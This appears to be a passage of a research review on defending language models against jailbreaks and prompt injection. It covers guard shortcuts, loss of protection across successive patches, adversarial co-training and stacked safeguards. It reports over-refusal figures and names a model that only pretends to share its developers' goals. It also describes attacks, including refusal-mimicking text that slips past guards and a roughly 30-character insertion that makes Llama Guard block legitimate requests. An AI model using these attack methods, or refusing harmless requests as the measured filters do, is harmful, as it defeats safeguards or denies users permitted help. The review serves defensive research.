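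A shortcut can cause mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) similarly describes safety training as prone to overfitting to the patterns in its training data. If a jailbreak works because of mismatched generalisation, other gaps should remain after a patch, because the patch doesn't change how the model handles inputs it doesn't cover. Gaps can also grow without a patch as models become more capable. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 could follow some disguised requests that the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't understand. If a jailbreak works because of competing objectives, gaps should also remain when a patch teaches the model to put safety first only in one setting, such as role-play. A patch that makes the model give safety more weight everywhere should help it resist more jailbreaks but also lead it to refuse more harmless requests.

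In 2023, Wei and colleagues cited evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. Every role-play attack they tried on the model failed, but it also refused a harmless request in the same role-play form. This suggests it had learned to refuse requests in that form whether or not they were harmful. For each of the 32 harmful requests in their main test, at least one other attack worked. They couldn't compare the model with a version that lacked the role-play training, so the case doesn't show whether the training made those other attacks more effective.

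The best measurements of shortcuts come from defences against prompt injection. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two fine-tuning defences on Llama 3 and Mistral in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. In the training data, the injected instructions often came late in the prompt, but position alone should not affect whether a question is treated as an attack. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted refusals for each. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the four defended models refused 1% to 6% of the first questions and 34% to 90% of the second. The undefended models refused no more than 4% of either. On two harder exams, the defended models also refused second questions more often than first ones, by 13 to 68 percentage points, although on one of these exams undefended Mistral refused 24% of the first questions and 16% of the second.

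They also tested five filters on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, then removed those words and tested the filters again.

| Filter | Blocked with the words | Blocked without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| PromptGuard2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The words account for more than half of ProtectAIv2's wrongly blocked prompts and most of PromptGuard2's. The other three filters blocked nearly as many prompts without the words, so something else must have caused the blocking. FMOPS and Deepset also blocked about 65% of ordinary harmless prompts, which suggests they are too strict in general.

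The wording of refusals in the safety training data can also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates these refusals into a statement of refusal and an explanation of the reason. The statements, which tend to follow a template, contributed significantly to over-refusal.

Researchers have therefore shown that language models learn shortcuts, but mostly by counting how often the models refuse harmless requests. To show an induced weakness, they would need to find that a model started with a broad ability to recognize what makes a request harmful, then lost some of it because the new training rewarded an easier rule. That is possible in principle, but none of these studies tested for it.

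### When the defence becomes the target

Guard models can learn shortcuts too, which gives attackers a new weakness to exploit. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that many guards treat refusal-like wording as a sign that an answer is safe, whatever else it contains. The training data probably explain this. In WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful", so a guard can classify them correctly by recognising refusals instead of harm.

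Feng and colleagues measured how often this weakness reversed a correct verdict on 282 harmful answers. The rate was 38% for WildGuard, which was trained on that dataset, and 16% and 22% for two guards whose training data had a similar imbalance. It was 5% to 6% for two others, whose training data included a wider variety of safe answers, and unrelated wording caused almost as many reversals in those two. Small guards, which are cheaper to run, usually did worse than large ones from the same family, by an average of six to seven percentage points.

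A guard like this only blocks answers, so any harmful answer it misses would have got through without it too. That would change if the developer relaxed the main model's own safety training because the guard was there.

Attackers can also exploit a safeguard's tendency to refuse harmless requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that an attacker who knew the weights of Llama Guard 3 could make it block over 97% of a user's legitimate requests by inserting about 30 characters into that user's prompt template. This is a denial-of-service attack, which stops people from using a service. Someone who can tamper with the software on a user's computer could also shut it down, but the researchers point out that a stream of refusals is harder to recognise as sabotage. In a hospital or a bank, the refusals could do real damage before anyone found the cause.

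The defence does cause this weakness, because the attack works by triggering the filter. But no jailbreak succeeds more often as a result, so it isn't an induced weakness in the strict sense, and a vulnerability profile wouldn't include it. A patch that makes refusals stricter probably makes the attack easier, since more harmless requests will already be close to being blocked. The study didn't test that directly.

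### Why a trade-off isn't inevitable

None of these mechanisms implies that fixing one weakness must create another. The proof about competing attacks applies to a dataset in which no feature survives both attacks, and Tramèr and Boneh caution that such simple data may not resemble what models encounter in practice. In jailbreaks, at least one feature survives a change of method, because a request for a weapon has the same aim in a role-play as in a cipher. If the model can recognise that aim, a defence that responds to it could help against both methods.

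Training on both kinds of error can also remove the side effect. Chen and colleagues designed a method that teaches a model to treat a sentence as similar to its synonym version and different from its antonym version. The table shows how often attacks on BERT succeeded after four kinds of training. SAFER is the defence that made antonym attacks more effective, and A2T is another defence against synonym attacks.

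| Training | Synonym attacks | Antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Balanced training made both attacks less successful than against the ordinary model, so it created no new weakness. A2T also avoided the side effect, without using any antonym examples. But neither method protected against synonyms as well as SAFER did. A developer can therefore improve protection against both attacks and still have to choose how much of each to aim for.

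The image results are similar. When Rauter and colleagues trained their classifier on both kinds of example, it scored 79.0% on sensitivity examples and 71.0% on invariance examples. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it lost about ten points of protection against sensitivity examples, but the loss on invariance examples shrank from 22 points to nine. People labelled the invariance examples for this training. The algorithm that generated the images often mislabelled them, and training on its labels did much more harm. Tramèr and colleagues had less success with a simpler remedy, rotating and shifting the training images. This made their defended classifiers agree with people more often, but those trained to ignore large changes still did worse than an undefended classifier.

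Training on more varied attacks can also help a model resist unfamiliar ones. Jiang and Singh tested their models on six kinds of alteration absent from the training, including artificial fog and snow. The RAMP model withstood all six on 26% of images, compared with 13% to 19% for models trained against a single kind of attack. The harmless lookalikes in WildJailbreak may have a similar effect on language models.

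Sometimes a developer can remove a shortcut after training. In seven guards, Feng and colleagues found and suppressed a few of the attention heads and neurons that made the guards rely on refusal-like wording. The average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards remained about as good at detecting ordinary harmful answers, and their scores for recognising genuine refusals changed by no more than about two points.

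## Do earlier protections survive when new patches are added?

Developers usually patch a model more than once, training a new fix as people find new jailbreaks. Each fix may work when it is released, but a later fix could undo some of the protection an earlier one added. To find out, testers have to rerun the old attacks after every new patch, and few studies do this.

The results of such a test fit in a grid. Let m(i, j) be the share of attacks from family j that the model resists after patch i, and let T be the latest patch. Researchers summarise the grid with a measure called backward transfer:

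backward transfer = average of m(T, j) − m(j, j) over all earlier families j

A negative number means that the model has forgotten some of its protection since it learned it.

### How one patch erases another

Training a model against a new attack changes its weights to reduce its loss, a measure of its error, on examples of that attack. The same weights also affect how the model handles older attacks. Let g_new and g_old be the gradients for the new attack and an old one (the directions in which changing the weights raises each loss fastest). A small training step of size η against the new attack changes the loss on the old one by roughly −η(g_old · g_new). The new patch therefore also helps against the old attack when the gradients point in similar directions, but undoes some of the earlier protection when they point in opposing directions. Testing only on the new attack would not detect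 this loss of protection.

Earlier protections sometimes survived and sometimes didn't when Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) patched an image classifier against four attacks in turn, in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. The first attack alters an image by a limited total amount, the second warps it slightly, the third makes a small change to every pixel and the fourth shifts the colours. In the simplest version, each patch used only the newest attack. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under each attack.

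| Latest patch | Limited total change | Warping | Every pixel | Colour shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited total change | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% |
| Warping | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% |
| Every pixel | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
| Colour shift | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% |

Whether an earlier protection survives depends on which patch is added next. The warping patch lowered the classifier's accuracy against the first attack by 24 points. The next patch restored all of that accuracy without using any examples of the attack, but it removed most of the protection against warping.

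The warping patch also cut accuracy from 28.4% to 6.1% under an attack that makes small changes to every pixel. The developer in this scenario had not yet patched against that attack, and the classifier's earlier protection from it was a by-product of the first patch. Someone who retested only the attacks already patched against would have missed the loss.

### Replaying old attacks and limiting change

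The most obvious way to preserve earlier protections is to mix some examples of the old attacks into each new round of training, which researchers call replay. In a rough parallel, some of the bacterial populations that Barbosa and colleagues studied lost their resistance to gentamicin, but only if the researchers had stopped giving it to them.

Another remedy is to add a term to the training objective that penalizes change. The penalty can discourage the weights from drifting from their earlier values, or the model's outputs from moving under attack. Dai and colleagues used the second kind. A classifier computes a score for each category before choosing one, and their penalty is the largest distance an attack can move those scores. They prove that the gap between a classifier's losses under two attacks is limited by the sum of the two attacks' largest distances, plus a term for sampling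 error. If neither attack can move the scores far, the classifier can't do much worse against one than against the other.

With the penalty, the warping patch reduced accuracy under the first attack from 69.8% to 62.2%. Without it, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. After all four patches, however, replay had made more difference than the penalty. In the version below, the researchers replayed one known attack at a time and more often chose the ones the classifier handled worst. The last column shows backward transfer, calculated here from their results.

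| Training for each patch | Accuracy under warping | Accuracy under the worst of the four attacks | Backward transfer, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 3.9% | 2.5% | −21.9 |
| Newest attack, with penalty | 25.8% | 19.2% | −19.5 |
| Replay | 44.8% | 29.4% | −2.6 |
| Replay, with penalty | 58.5% | 34.9% | −2.8 |

The penalty made the classifier much stronger overall, partly by giving it some resistance to warping before the warping patch. But without replay, the classifier still lost nearly as much of what each patch had taught it as it did without the penalty. The losses also varied widely between attacks. When the classifier was trained on only the newest attack, its accuracy dropped by 51 points under warping and by three points under the first attack.

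A developer could avoid the problem by retraining from scratch on every known attack. In this experiment, the best version of that approach reached 37.4% under the worst of the four attacks, slightly better than replay with the penalty, but it took 61 hours of training compared with 27 for replay with the penalty. Retraining from scratch had a clearer advantage on two other image collections.

The nearest equivalent for language models concerns prompt injection. Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, trained Llama 3.1 8B against nine kinds of injected instruction, one after another, then returned to the earlier ones. Their method samples several answers to each prompt, has a judge mark each one safe or unsafe, and makes the safe answers more likely. It also replays old examples, favouring those the model now handles badly. For each stored example it calculates a margin:

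margin = log(probability of the safe answer) − log(probability of the unsafe answer)

The method replays each example with probability proportional to exp(−margin/η). Here η controls how strongly the method favours hard examples. With η at 1, an example with a margin of −1 is about 20 times as likely to be replayed as one with a margin of +2. The method recalculates the margins before each new patch, so examples that the model has started to forget become more likely to be replayed.

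| Training method | Final attack success | Backward transfer | Average resistance over the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted replay | 3.5% | +0.028 | 0.850 |
| Uniform replay | 16.3% | +0.003 | 0.600 |
| DPO | 33.5% | −0.231 | 0.626 |

Replay alone didn't prevent forgetting, since the version with DPO also used it and still lost earlier protections. Sood and colleagues think DPO fitted the model too closely to the latest attack. Their own method trains the model using its current answers instead of a fixed set, which may expose a weakness while there is still time to correct it.

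The results for uniform replay show a limitation of backward transfer as a measure. The model had forgotten almost nothing by the end, yet its average resistance was far lower than with weighted replay. It may have lost protection midway and recovered it, or it may never have learned some of the defences properly. Backward transfer measures only the change in protection, and a model can't forget a defence it never learned, so testers also need to report the level of protection.

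Weighted replay also worked less well on some models than on others, with backward transfer ranging from −0.052 to +0.028 across the three that Sood and colleagues tested. They checked that the defended Llama could still answer exam questions, but that check doesn't show how often it refuses harmless requests that resemble an injection.

### Learning from one example

Replay requires examples, and when a new jailbreak appears the developer may have seen only one. To get around this, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class after seeing a few examples, rather than try to build a defence that stops every jailbreak in advance.

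Their method generates more attacks like the one observed. A language model summarises the example's strategy and writes a new prompt in the same style with a different harmful aim. The researchers generated about 1,000 such prompts for each of six strategies and trained a guard model, Llama Guard 2, on them together with harmless conversations. They then adjusted the guard's threshold so it refused about as often as before. They did not change the models behind the guard.

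With one example of each jailbreak strategy, this defense cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same kinds of jailbreak and more than 15-fold on new variants, averaged over three models. The variants simulated attackers who alter a known method to get past the patch. Filters that searched for text patterns also worked well on the original kinds but lost much more of their effect on the variants.

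The generated prompts account for much of the improvement. Without them, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across the original and altered versions, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. The researchers repeated examples to keep the training sets the same size, so the benefit came from variety rather than extra training. Using a more capable model to generate the prompts also helped, though less consistently.

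Peng and colleagues varied how many examples of each strategy they gave the guard, but not the order of the strategies. Their experiment therefore shows how quickly a guard can learn several new attacks, but it doesn't test whether the guard would still block the first attack after learning the sixth.

### Updating a guard while it is in use

A developer who updates only a guard model can't damage the main model's refusals, but the guard can still lose protections it learned earlier. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studied a small guard, built on the 137-million-parameter GPT-2, that learns from unfamiliar attacks as they arrive.

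To check whether a prompt is unfamiliar, the guard measures how far the prompt's activations lie from the averages for known safe and known unsafe prompts, allowing for how much ordinary prompts vary in each direction. If the prompt is further away than 99% of the training examples, the system treats it as new and updates the guard. The update uses LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In a test with ten kinds of jailbreak, this procedure caught 95.5% of the unfamiliar prompts.

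The guard needed a median of two updates, each on a single prompt, to reach its best performance against a new attack. Two versions of Llama Guard 3 needed a median of four. The guards learned template attacks easily. Encoded text and translation into Zulu took longer, and the guards sometimes levelled off at a lower success rate.

To test for forgetting, Yang and colleagues used the same 954 ordinary prompts, safe and unsafe, after each update. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, ended at a median of 85%, against 80% for the larger Llama Guard. But AdaptiveGuard had an advantage, because its original training data came from the same collection as these prompts. Its score moved by no more than 0.4 points during the updates, which is better evidence of retention than its lead over Llama Guard. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of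 using LoRA, the median fell to 80%.

For most of their study, Yang and colleagues reset the guard before each new attack. They also ran a version that learned all ten attacks in sequence, and it blocked 100% of the test prompts for every attack. They conclude that the guard retains its protection against earlier attacks, but they describe testing it on each attack after the update for that attack, which gives the m(j, j) values in the grid. Without the m(T, j) values, which come from testing each attack after the final update, we can't calculate how much protection the guard lost.

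The ordinary prompts were also short and in natural English. A guard that learned to block everything in Zulu would stop the Zulu attacks without lowering its score on the ordinary prompts, but it would be useless to people who speak Zulu. Every prompt used for updates in the experiment was a jailbreak. In real use, an unfamiliar prompt may be harmless, so a deployed guard would need some other way to decide which ones it should learn to block.

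*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) adds safety rules, drawn from earlier jailbreak attempts, to an external memory instead of retraining the model or a guard. New training can't overwrite a stored rule, though the model still has to apply the right one as the collection grows. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) updates a separate model that rewrites prompts. Because this model learns during use, someone who sends many similar prompts could push its updates too far in one direction. To address this, the method replays harmful and harmless examples and penalizes moving too far from the earlier weights.

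### Returning to an earlier attack

In *Test-Time Immunization*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) retested a model on an earlier jailbreak after exposing it to a new one. Their system checks a model's answers for signs that a jailbreak has worked, stores the prompts responsible and trains the model to refuse them. They tested it on a model that reads both images and text, using two attacks that put the harmful request into a picture. The model faced 500 examples of the first attack, then 500 of the second, then 500 more of the first. The attacks succeeded 1.4%, 6.6% and 0.0% of the time, respectively.

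The second patch alone could explain the zero, which Yu and colleagues read as evidence that the first protection survived. When they trained the model only against the second attack and then froze it, the first attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero. The model could therefore have lost everything it learned in the first round without changing the result.

Training against the two attacks in reverse order would be a better test. Training against the first attack lowered the success rate of the second only from 99.8% to 84.3%, so a loss of protection against the second would still show up in the results. The tester would also have to stop the system from learning during the final round and, to measure retention without replay, remove the stored prompts from the training in between. With replay, the test would still show whether the whole system keeps its protection, which is what matters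 to a developer.

### Training attackers and defenders together

A developer can train a model to find new jailbreaks, rather than wait for people to find them, and update the defence in response. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) did this for two rounds in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, starting from a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers. In each round, an attacking model searched for prompts that jailbroke the defender and learned from its successes. The researchers then trained the defender to refuse those prompts.

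To limit forgetting, each new defender was trained on the collected attacks, starting from the original model rather than the previous defender. The average success rate of five known kinds of jailbreak fell from 15.0% to 0.2% after one round and 0.0% after two. This is encouraging, but one attack, which disguises requests as code, accounted for nearly all of the original 15%. The other four succeeded at most 4% of the time to begin with, so there was little room to improve against them.

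The attacker's success rate, with eight tries per request, fell from 73% to 7%. Role-play and fictional scenarios made up about a quarter of the successful strategies in the first round and less than 5% in the second, as the attacker switched to methods such as neutral technical language.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, also train the two sides in turn, holding one fixed while the other improves. They prove that if a safe answer is always available, a defender that gives its best response to every possible prompt will always be safe. But no practical training process produces such a defender, and the proof doesn't establish how close a trained model will come. The training data contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and the defender loses reward for refusing the harmless ones.

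*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the released defenders from both earlier projects against a new attacker. With up to 60 tries per request, the attacker succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests. The 7% above came from a weaker attacker with fewer tries, so the two results don't conflict. They suggest that a defender's record against the attacker it trained against predicts little about how it will fare against a different one.

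DARWIN's own defence is a guard model that starts from Qwen3Guard, an existing guard with eight billion parameters. It trains for 20 rounds, each starting from the guard produced by the last. Each round uses 500 examples, 50 harmful and 450 harmless, and half of each group are disguised as jailbreaks. The attacker looks for disguises that make the current guard allow a harmful prompt or block a harmless one.

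The finished guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine test sets, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard and 89.0% for the best rival. It also allowed 80% of the harmless prompts in a set designed to provoke over-refusal, compared with 59% for the best rival. When the researchers left the disguised harmless examples out of training, the guard allowed only 59% of these prompts, and when they left out all harmless examples, it allowed 25%. Both changes raised the share of harmful prompts caught, as one would expect from a guard that blocks more prompts overall.

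Continued updating seems to have helped. A guard trained on a fixed set of attacks from the final attacker caught 89.6% of harmful prompts, even with the same number of examples. A guard trained against a fixed attacker that generated new prompts each time caught at most 92.5%.

Qi and colleagues also saved the attacker and guard at seven stages and tested every attacker against every guard. Later guards resisted the early attackers better than early guards did, so the guard kept its earlier protection overall and added to it. This may be because the attacker adds new strategies to its collection without discarding effective old ones. If the guard becomes vulnerable to one of them again, the attacker can find that weakness and put it back into the training data. This is a form of replay focused on whatever the guard currently gets wrong, much like the weighted replay in COPA.

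However, the comparison uses each attacker's overall success rate, so gains against some families could hide a loss against another. Attacks from families that the researchers had kept out of training still succeeded 26% of the time at the end, down from 54% at an early stage. Those prompts were fixed in advance, and an attacker who could adjust them to the guard's responses would probably do better.

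### What fast patching asks of developers

Peng and colleagues, whose team included researchers at Anthropic, write that for rapid patching to work outside the laboratory, a company needs to learn of new jailbreaks before many people misuse them, and to build, test and release updates quickly. It can learn of jailbreaks through monitoring and through bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. The approach suits harms that build up over many uses, not those that a single answer could cause.

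A developer rushing to release a patch has less time to rerun old attacks and check that earlier protections still work. Automation can help. A company that stores past jailbreaks to replay in training can hold some back and automatically test each update against them before release. If it also published the success rate for each family of jailbreaks before and after the update, outsiders could check whether earlier protections had weakened.

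## Does stacking several defences help?

Doctors sometimes give a patient several antibiotics at once, partly to slow the evolution of resistance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one bacterium in 100 million has a mutation that protects it from drug A, and an equally rare mutation protects against drug B. An infection of a billion bacteria will contain about ten that can survive A and about ten that can survive B, so with either drug alone, a few survivors could multiply and bring the infection back. If the two mutations arise independently, the chance that any of the billion has both is only about one in ten million, so when the patient takes both drugs, each kills the bacteria that survive the other.

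The British Medical Research Council pioneered this kind of treatment for tuberculosis, using the first randomised clinical trials. Denis Mitchison and Wallace Fox led the work, and doctors later extended the approach to leprosy, HIV and cancer, according to *Can We Prevent Antimicrobial Resistance by Using Antimicrobials Better?* (2013). Tuberculosis suits the approach because the bacterium becomes resistant through mutations in its own chromosome and doesn't pick up resistance genes from other species. HIV also suits it because the virus needs several mutations to resist a combination of antiviral drugs.

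The argument fails if a single change defeats both drugs, as a mutation that adds efflux pumps can, or if the bacteria acquire resistance genes from one another. In *The effect of combining antibiotics on resistance*, Siedentop, Kachalov and colleagues (2024) looked for trials that had compared more antibiotics with fewer and checked patients for new resistant bacteria. They found 42 trials, and 29 of them, with 5,054 patients in total, had enough data to combine. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that patients who took more antibiotics acquired resistant bacteria less often.

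| Infection | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 1.23 | 0.68 to 2.25 |
| *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.55 |
| *Mycobacterium avium* complex, relatives of the tuberculosis bacterium | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.52 |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 3.42 | 1.03 to 11.43 |

Drug combinations clearly helped against two kinds of bacteria and may have done harm against a third. The overall figure is compatible with either benefit or harm. Most of the 42 trials were too small to detect even a large effect on resistance, and only nine had explicitly defined resistance as an outcome. Tuberculosis is the best-known success, but only two tuberculosis trials met the criteria, and no patient in either acquired resistance, so they contribute nothing to the table.

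The results also depend on what the combination replaced. When the two groups of patients had no antibiotic in common, those who took more drugs had 4.73 times the odds of acquiring resistance, perhaps because the drugs differed in strength or because resistance to some of them was already common. When the groups shared a drug and the researchers counted only resistance to that drug, those who took more drugs had 0.39 times the odds. Adding a second drug therefore seems to protect the first, but a pair of drugs isn't necessarily better than a different drug used alone.

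Patients who took more antibiotics were also more likely to need a change of treatment because of side effects. For *P. aeruginosa*, *Evidence-Based Treatment of Pseudomonas aeruginosa Infections* (2023) cites a review of 69 studies in which adding an aminoglycoside to a β-lactam didn't reduce resistance but caused more kidney damage.

Bacteria can become resistant to a combination of drugs without becoming more resistant to each drug in it. In *The evolution of resistance to synergistic multi-drug combinations is more complex* (2023), Lozano-Huntelman, Bullivant and colleagues bred a skin bacterium, *Staphylococcus epidermidis*, to resist either one of six antibiotics or one of four three-drug combinations. Every combination included piperacillin and tetracycline, yet the strains that resisted the combinations showed no significant change in their response to either drug alone. The researchers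 did find 86 changes in response to single drugs, of which 71 were increases in sensitivity.

Resistance to one drug was an equally poor predictor of resistance to the combinations. Strains that resisted piperacillin remained susceptible to all four combinations, even though each contained piperacillin. Strains that resisted erythromycin or neomycin grew in all four, including those that contained neither drug. The combinations used low doses that each did little alone, so a bacterium could survive the mixture even if a full dose of any ingredient would have stopped it. Still, testing the drugs separately would have been a misleading way to predict how the combinations performed, and the same could be true of testing jailbreak defences separately.

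### How much a second layer adds

The equivalent of a bacterium with both mutations is a jailbreak that gets past every layer of a stack. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that get past each of two layers when both face the same attacks. The share that gets past both is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. It is zero if the layers fail independently, positive if they tend to miss the same attacks and negative if they tend to miss different ones. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) use it in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* to explain what a developer has to know before stacking defences.

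If each of two layers lets through 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the correlation between their failures is ρ = 0.5, 5.5% get past both, because the second layer stops 45% of the attacks that the first misses instead of 90%. With ρ = 1, both layers miss the same attacks, so the second adds no protection.

A weak layer can therefore be a better addition than a strong one. Suppose the developer could instead add a layer that lets through 30% of attacks but fails independently of the first. Only 3% would get past both, compared with 5.5% for the stronger but correlated layer.

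In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) argue that combining AI safety techniques helps less when their failures are correlated. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once only one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai judged whether each of seven alignment techniques would fail under seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. The three techniques that are easiest to add to current models, including training on human ratings, had nearly all the same weaknesses. All but one of the seven could fail if a model generalised from its training in a dangerous way.

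These are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai describe them as exploratory. They also concern methods of giving models the right goals, not filters against jailbreaks, but the argument applies to filters too. Even guard models from two different companies could miss the same attacks if both were trained on similar data.

### Three ways to measure shared failures

The formula requires both layers to see the same prompts. That is harder to arrange than it sounds, because an adaptive attack uses different prompts for each defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

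- **Shared vulnerable requests.** The tester attacks each safeguard separately, with prompts designed for it, and checks whether the same harmful requests succeed against both.
- **Shared failures on one prompt.** The tester gives both safeguards identical prompts and checks whether they miss the same ones. This is what the formula describes.
- **Success against the whole stack.** The tester attacks the assembled system and counts how often the attack works.

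Two safeguards might both fail to stop a request for help with a weapon, but on different prompts, each of which the other safeguard would have caught. Testing safeguards separately also may not show how they perform together, because a layer that rewrites the prompt changes what later layers receive.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three with seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023. They used 100 harmful requests and ran each attack three times. A search algorithm wrote the main set of prompts by evolving fluent text, adapting them to the safeguard in use. They also tried a ready-made optimised suffix, which did not adapt to the safeguard, and an attack in which a language model rewrites its own prompts. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against each safeguard alone.

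| Safeguard | Ready-made suffix | Evolved fluent prompts | Prompts rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 74% | 22% |
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 72% | 24% |
| Filter for unusual strings of characters | 32% | 74% | 24% |
| Detector reading an early layer of the model | 32% | 75% | 21% |
| Detector reading a middle layer | 29% | 73% | 21% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 13% | 75% | 7% |
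| Majority vote over altered copies of the prompt | 5% | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 0% | 3% | 19% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the evolved prompts. The majority vote, which works much like SmoothLLM, helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no clear difference. Against the rewritten prompts, the guard model hardly helped, but the system prompt, which didn't help against the evolved ones, cut the success rate by two-thirds. The rewriting attack had only about a thirtieth as many tries, which explains why it succeeded less often in most rows but not why it succeeded more often against the guard model.

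This is a good reason to stack defences. A developer who tested only the evolved prompts would keep the guard and discard the system prompt, which worked best against rewriting. It also shows that the correlation between two layers depends on the attack and on the model they protect.

### Correlation without any safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed checked whether the same requests got past different safeguards. Pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646. But three runs of the evolving attack on the model with no safeguards had an average correlation of 0.620 with one another, so the correlations between safeguards are not strong evidence that they share weaknesses.

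Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so any two attacks on the same model will tend to succeed on the same requests. Of the 21 pairs of safeguards, five had correlations above the 0.620 baseline. The highest exceeded it by 0.026, which is less than the largest difference between the three baseline estimates (0.094). When the researchers adjusted for how easily each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation among pairs without the guard fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

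The safeguards' failures were still not independent. The baseline shows only that the experiment gives no grounds for attributing the correlation to similarities between the safeguards. These correlations would do little to help a developer choose which of the six weaker layers to combine.

The researchers also tried the same 800 prompts on every safeguard, taking 100 from the search against each safeguard and 100 from the search against the undefended model. The failures of the filter for improbable text and the early-layer detector had a correlation of exactly 1, but this figure is also misleading, because neither blocked a single prompt. Two other safeguards blocked 7 and 30 of the 800, while the guard blocked 786. The researchers had set the filters and detectors to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, so stricter settings might have caught more attacks but raised more false alarms.

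Even a high block rate can be misleading. On Llama 2 7B, which refuses far more readily than Vicuna, the middle-layer detector blocked 514 of 800 prompts but hardly changed how many attacks succeeded, because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend always running the same prompts on the undefended model too.

### Attacking the whole stack

The evolving attack succeeded on 2.3% of requests against all seven safeguards and 3.0% against the guard alone. That is a difference of two attempts out of 300, so the other six safeguards had no measurable effect.

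The researchers then removed the guard to test the other six layers together. The attack succeeded on 57.3% of requests, compared with 64.7% against the best of the six alone. If the layers had failed independently, it would have succeeded on about 14%, the product of its success rates against each layer. Four pairs of safeguards did no better than the stronger member of each pair, so the extra layer added overhead but no protection.

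Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the 57.3% with a more cautious prediction, the share of requests on which the separate attacks on all six safeguards had succeeded. That share was 47.3%, so the full stack was weaker than the tests of its parts suggested. They attribute the gap to interactions between the layers.

Chance in the attack could explain much of the gap, though. Suppose two safeguards do nothing, the attack succeeds on 74% of requests in any one run, and the correlation between runs is 0.62. According to the formula, two separate runs would both succeed on about 67% of requests. A tester using this method would therefore predict a 67% success rate against the pair, when the true rate is 74%. The study's figures for the two detectors are almost identical, with a predicted rate of 67% and a measured rate of 75%. With six separate runs, the prediction would be lower still. The practical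 advice holds whether or not chance explains the gap, because tests of single layers made the stack look safer than it was.

The stack's handling of harmless requests is better evidence that the defences interact. The researchers used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones, and counted both blocks by filters and refusals by the model.

| System | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Vicuna alone | 8% |
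| Guard model | 26% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 39% |
| Prompts refused with at least one safeguard alone | 60% |
| All seven safeguards together | 83% |

The stack refused 23 prompts that Vicuna had answered with each safeguard on its own. The prompts were fixed and the result was the same in all three runs, so chance in an attack can't explain these refusals. The system prompt and the majority vote both change how the model answers, and together they seem to have caused refusals that neither caused alone. The stack refused 398 of the 400 harmless prompts in a separate set designed to provoke over-refusal. Ordinary users would probably get fewer refusals, because most of their questions don't resemble harmful ones.

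On Llama 2, none of the 300 attempts to attack the full stack succeeded, but the stack also refused every harmless prompt in both sets. Llama 2 without safeguards already refused half of the first set and 88% of the second. With the guard removed, the attack succeeded on 6.3% of requests, slightly more than the 5.3% with the system prompt alone.

One layer, the majority vote, may even have made Llama 2 easier to jailbreak. The evolving attack succeeded on 50% of requests against the vote and 15% against the undefended model. Most of that difference came from the prompts, because the search against the vote happened to find stronger ones. When the researchers ran those same prompts both ways, 53% succeeded with the vote and 42% without it, possibly because altering the prompt disrupts the model's refusals more than it disrupts the attack. In that case, the vote turns a refusal into a harmful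 answer.

That would be an induced weakness, but a gap of this size could be due to chance. Prompts found by searching against the undefended model succeeded at almost equal rates, 17% with the vote and 15% without. On Vicuna, the vote clearly helped, reducing the success rate of the same kind of prompts from 76% to 54%.

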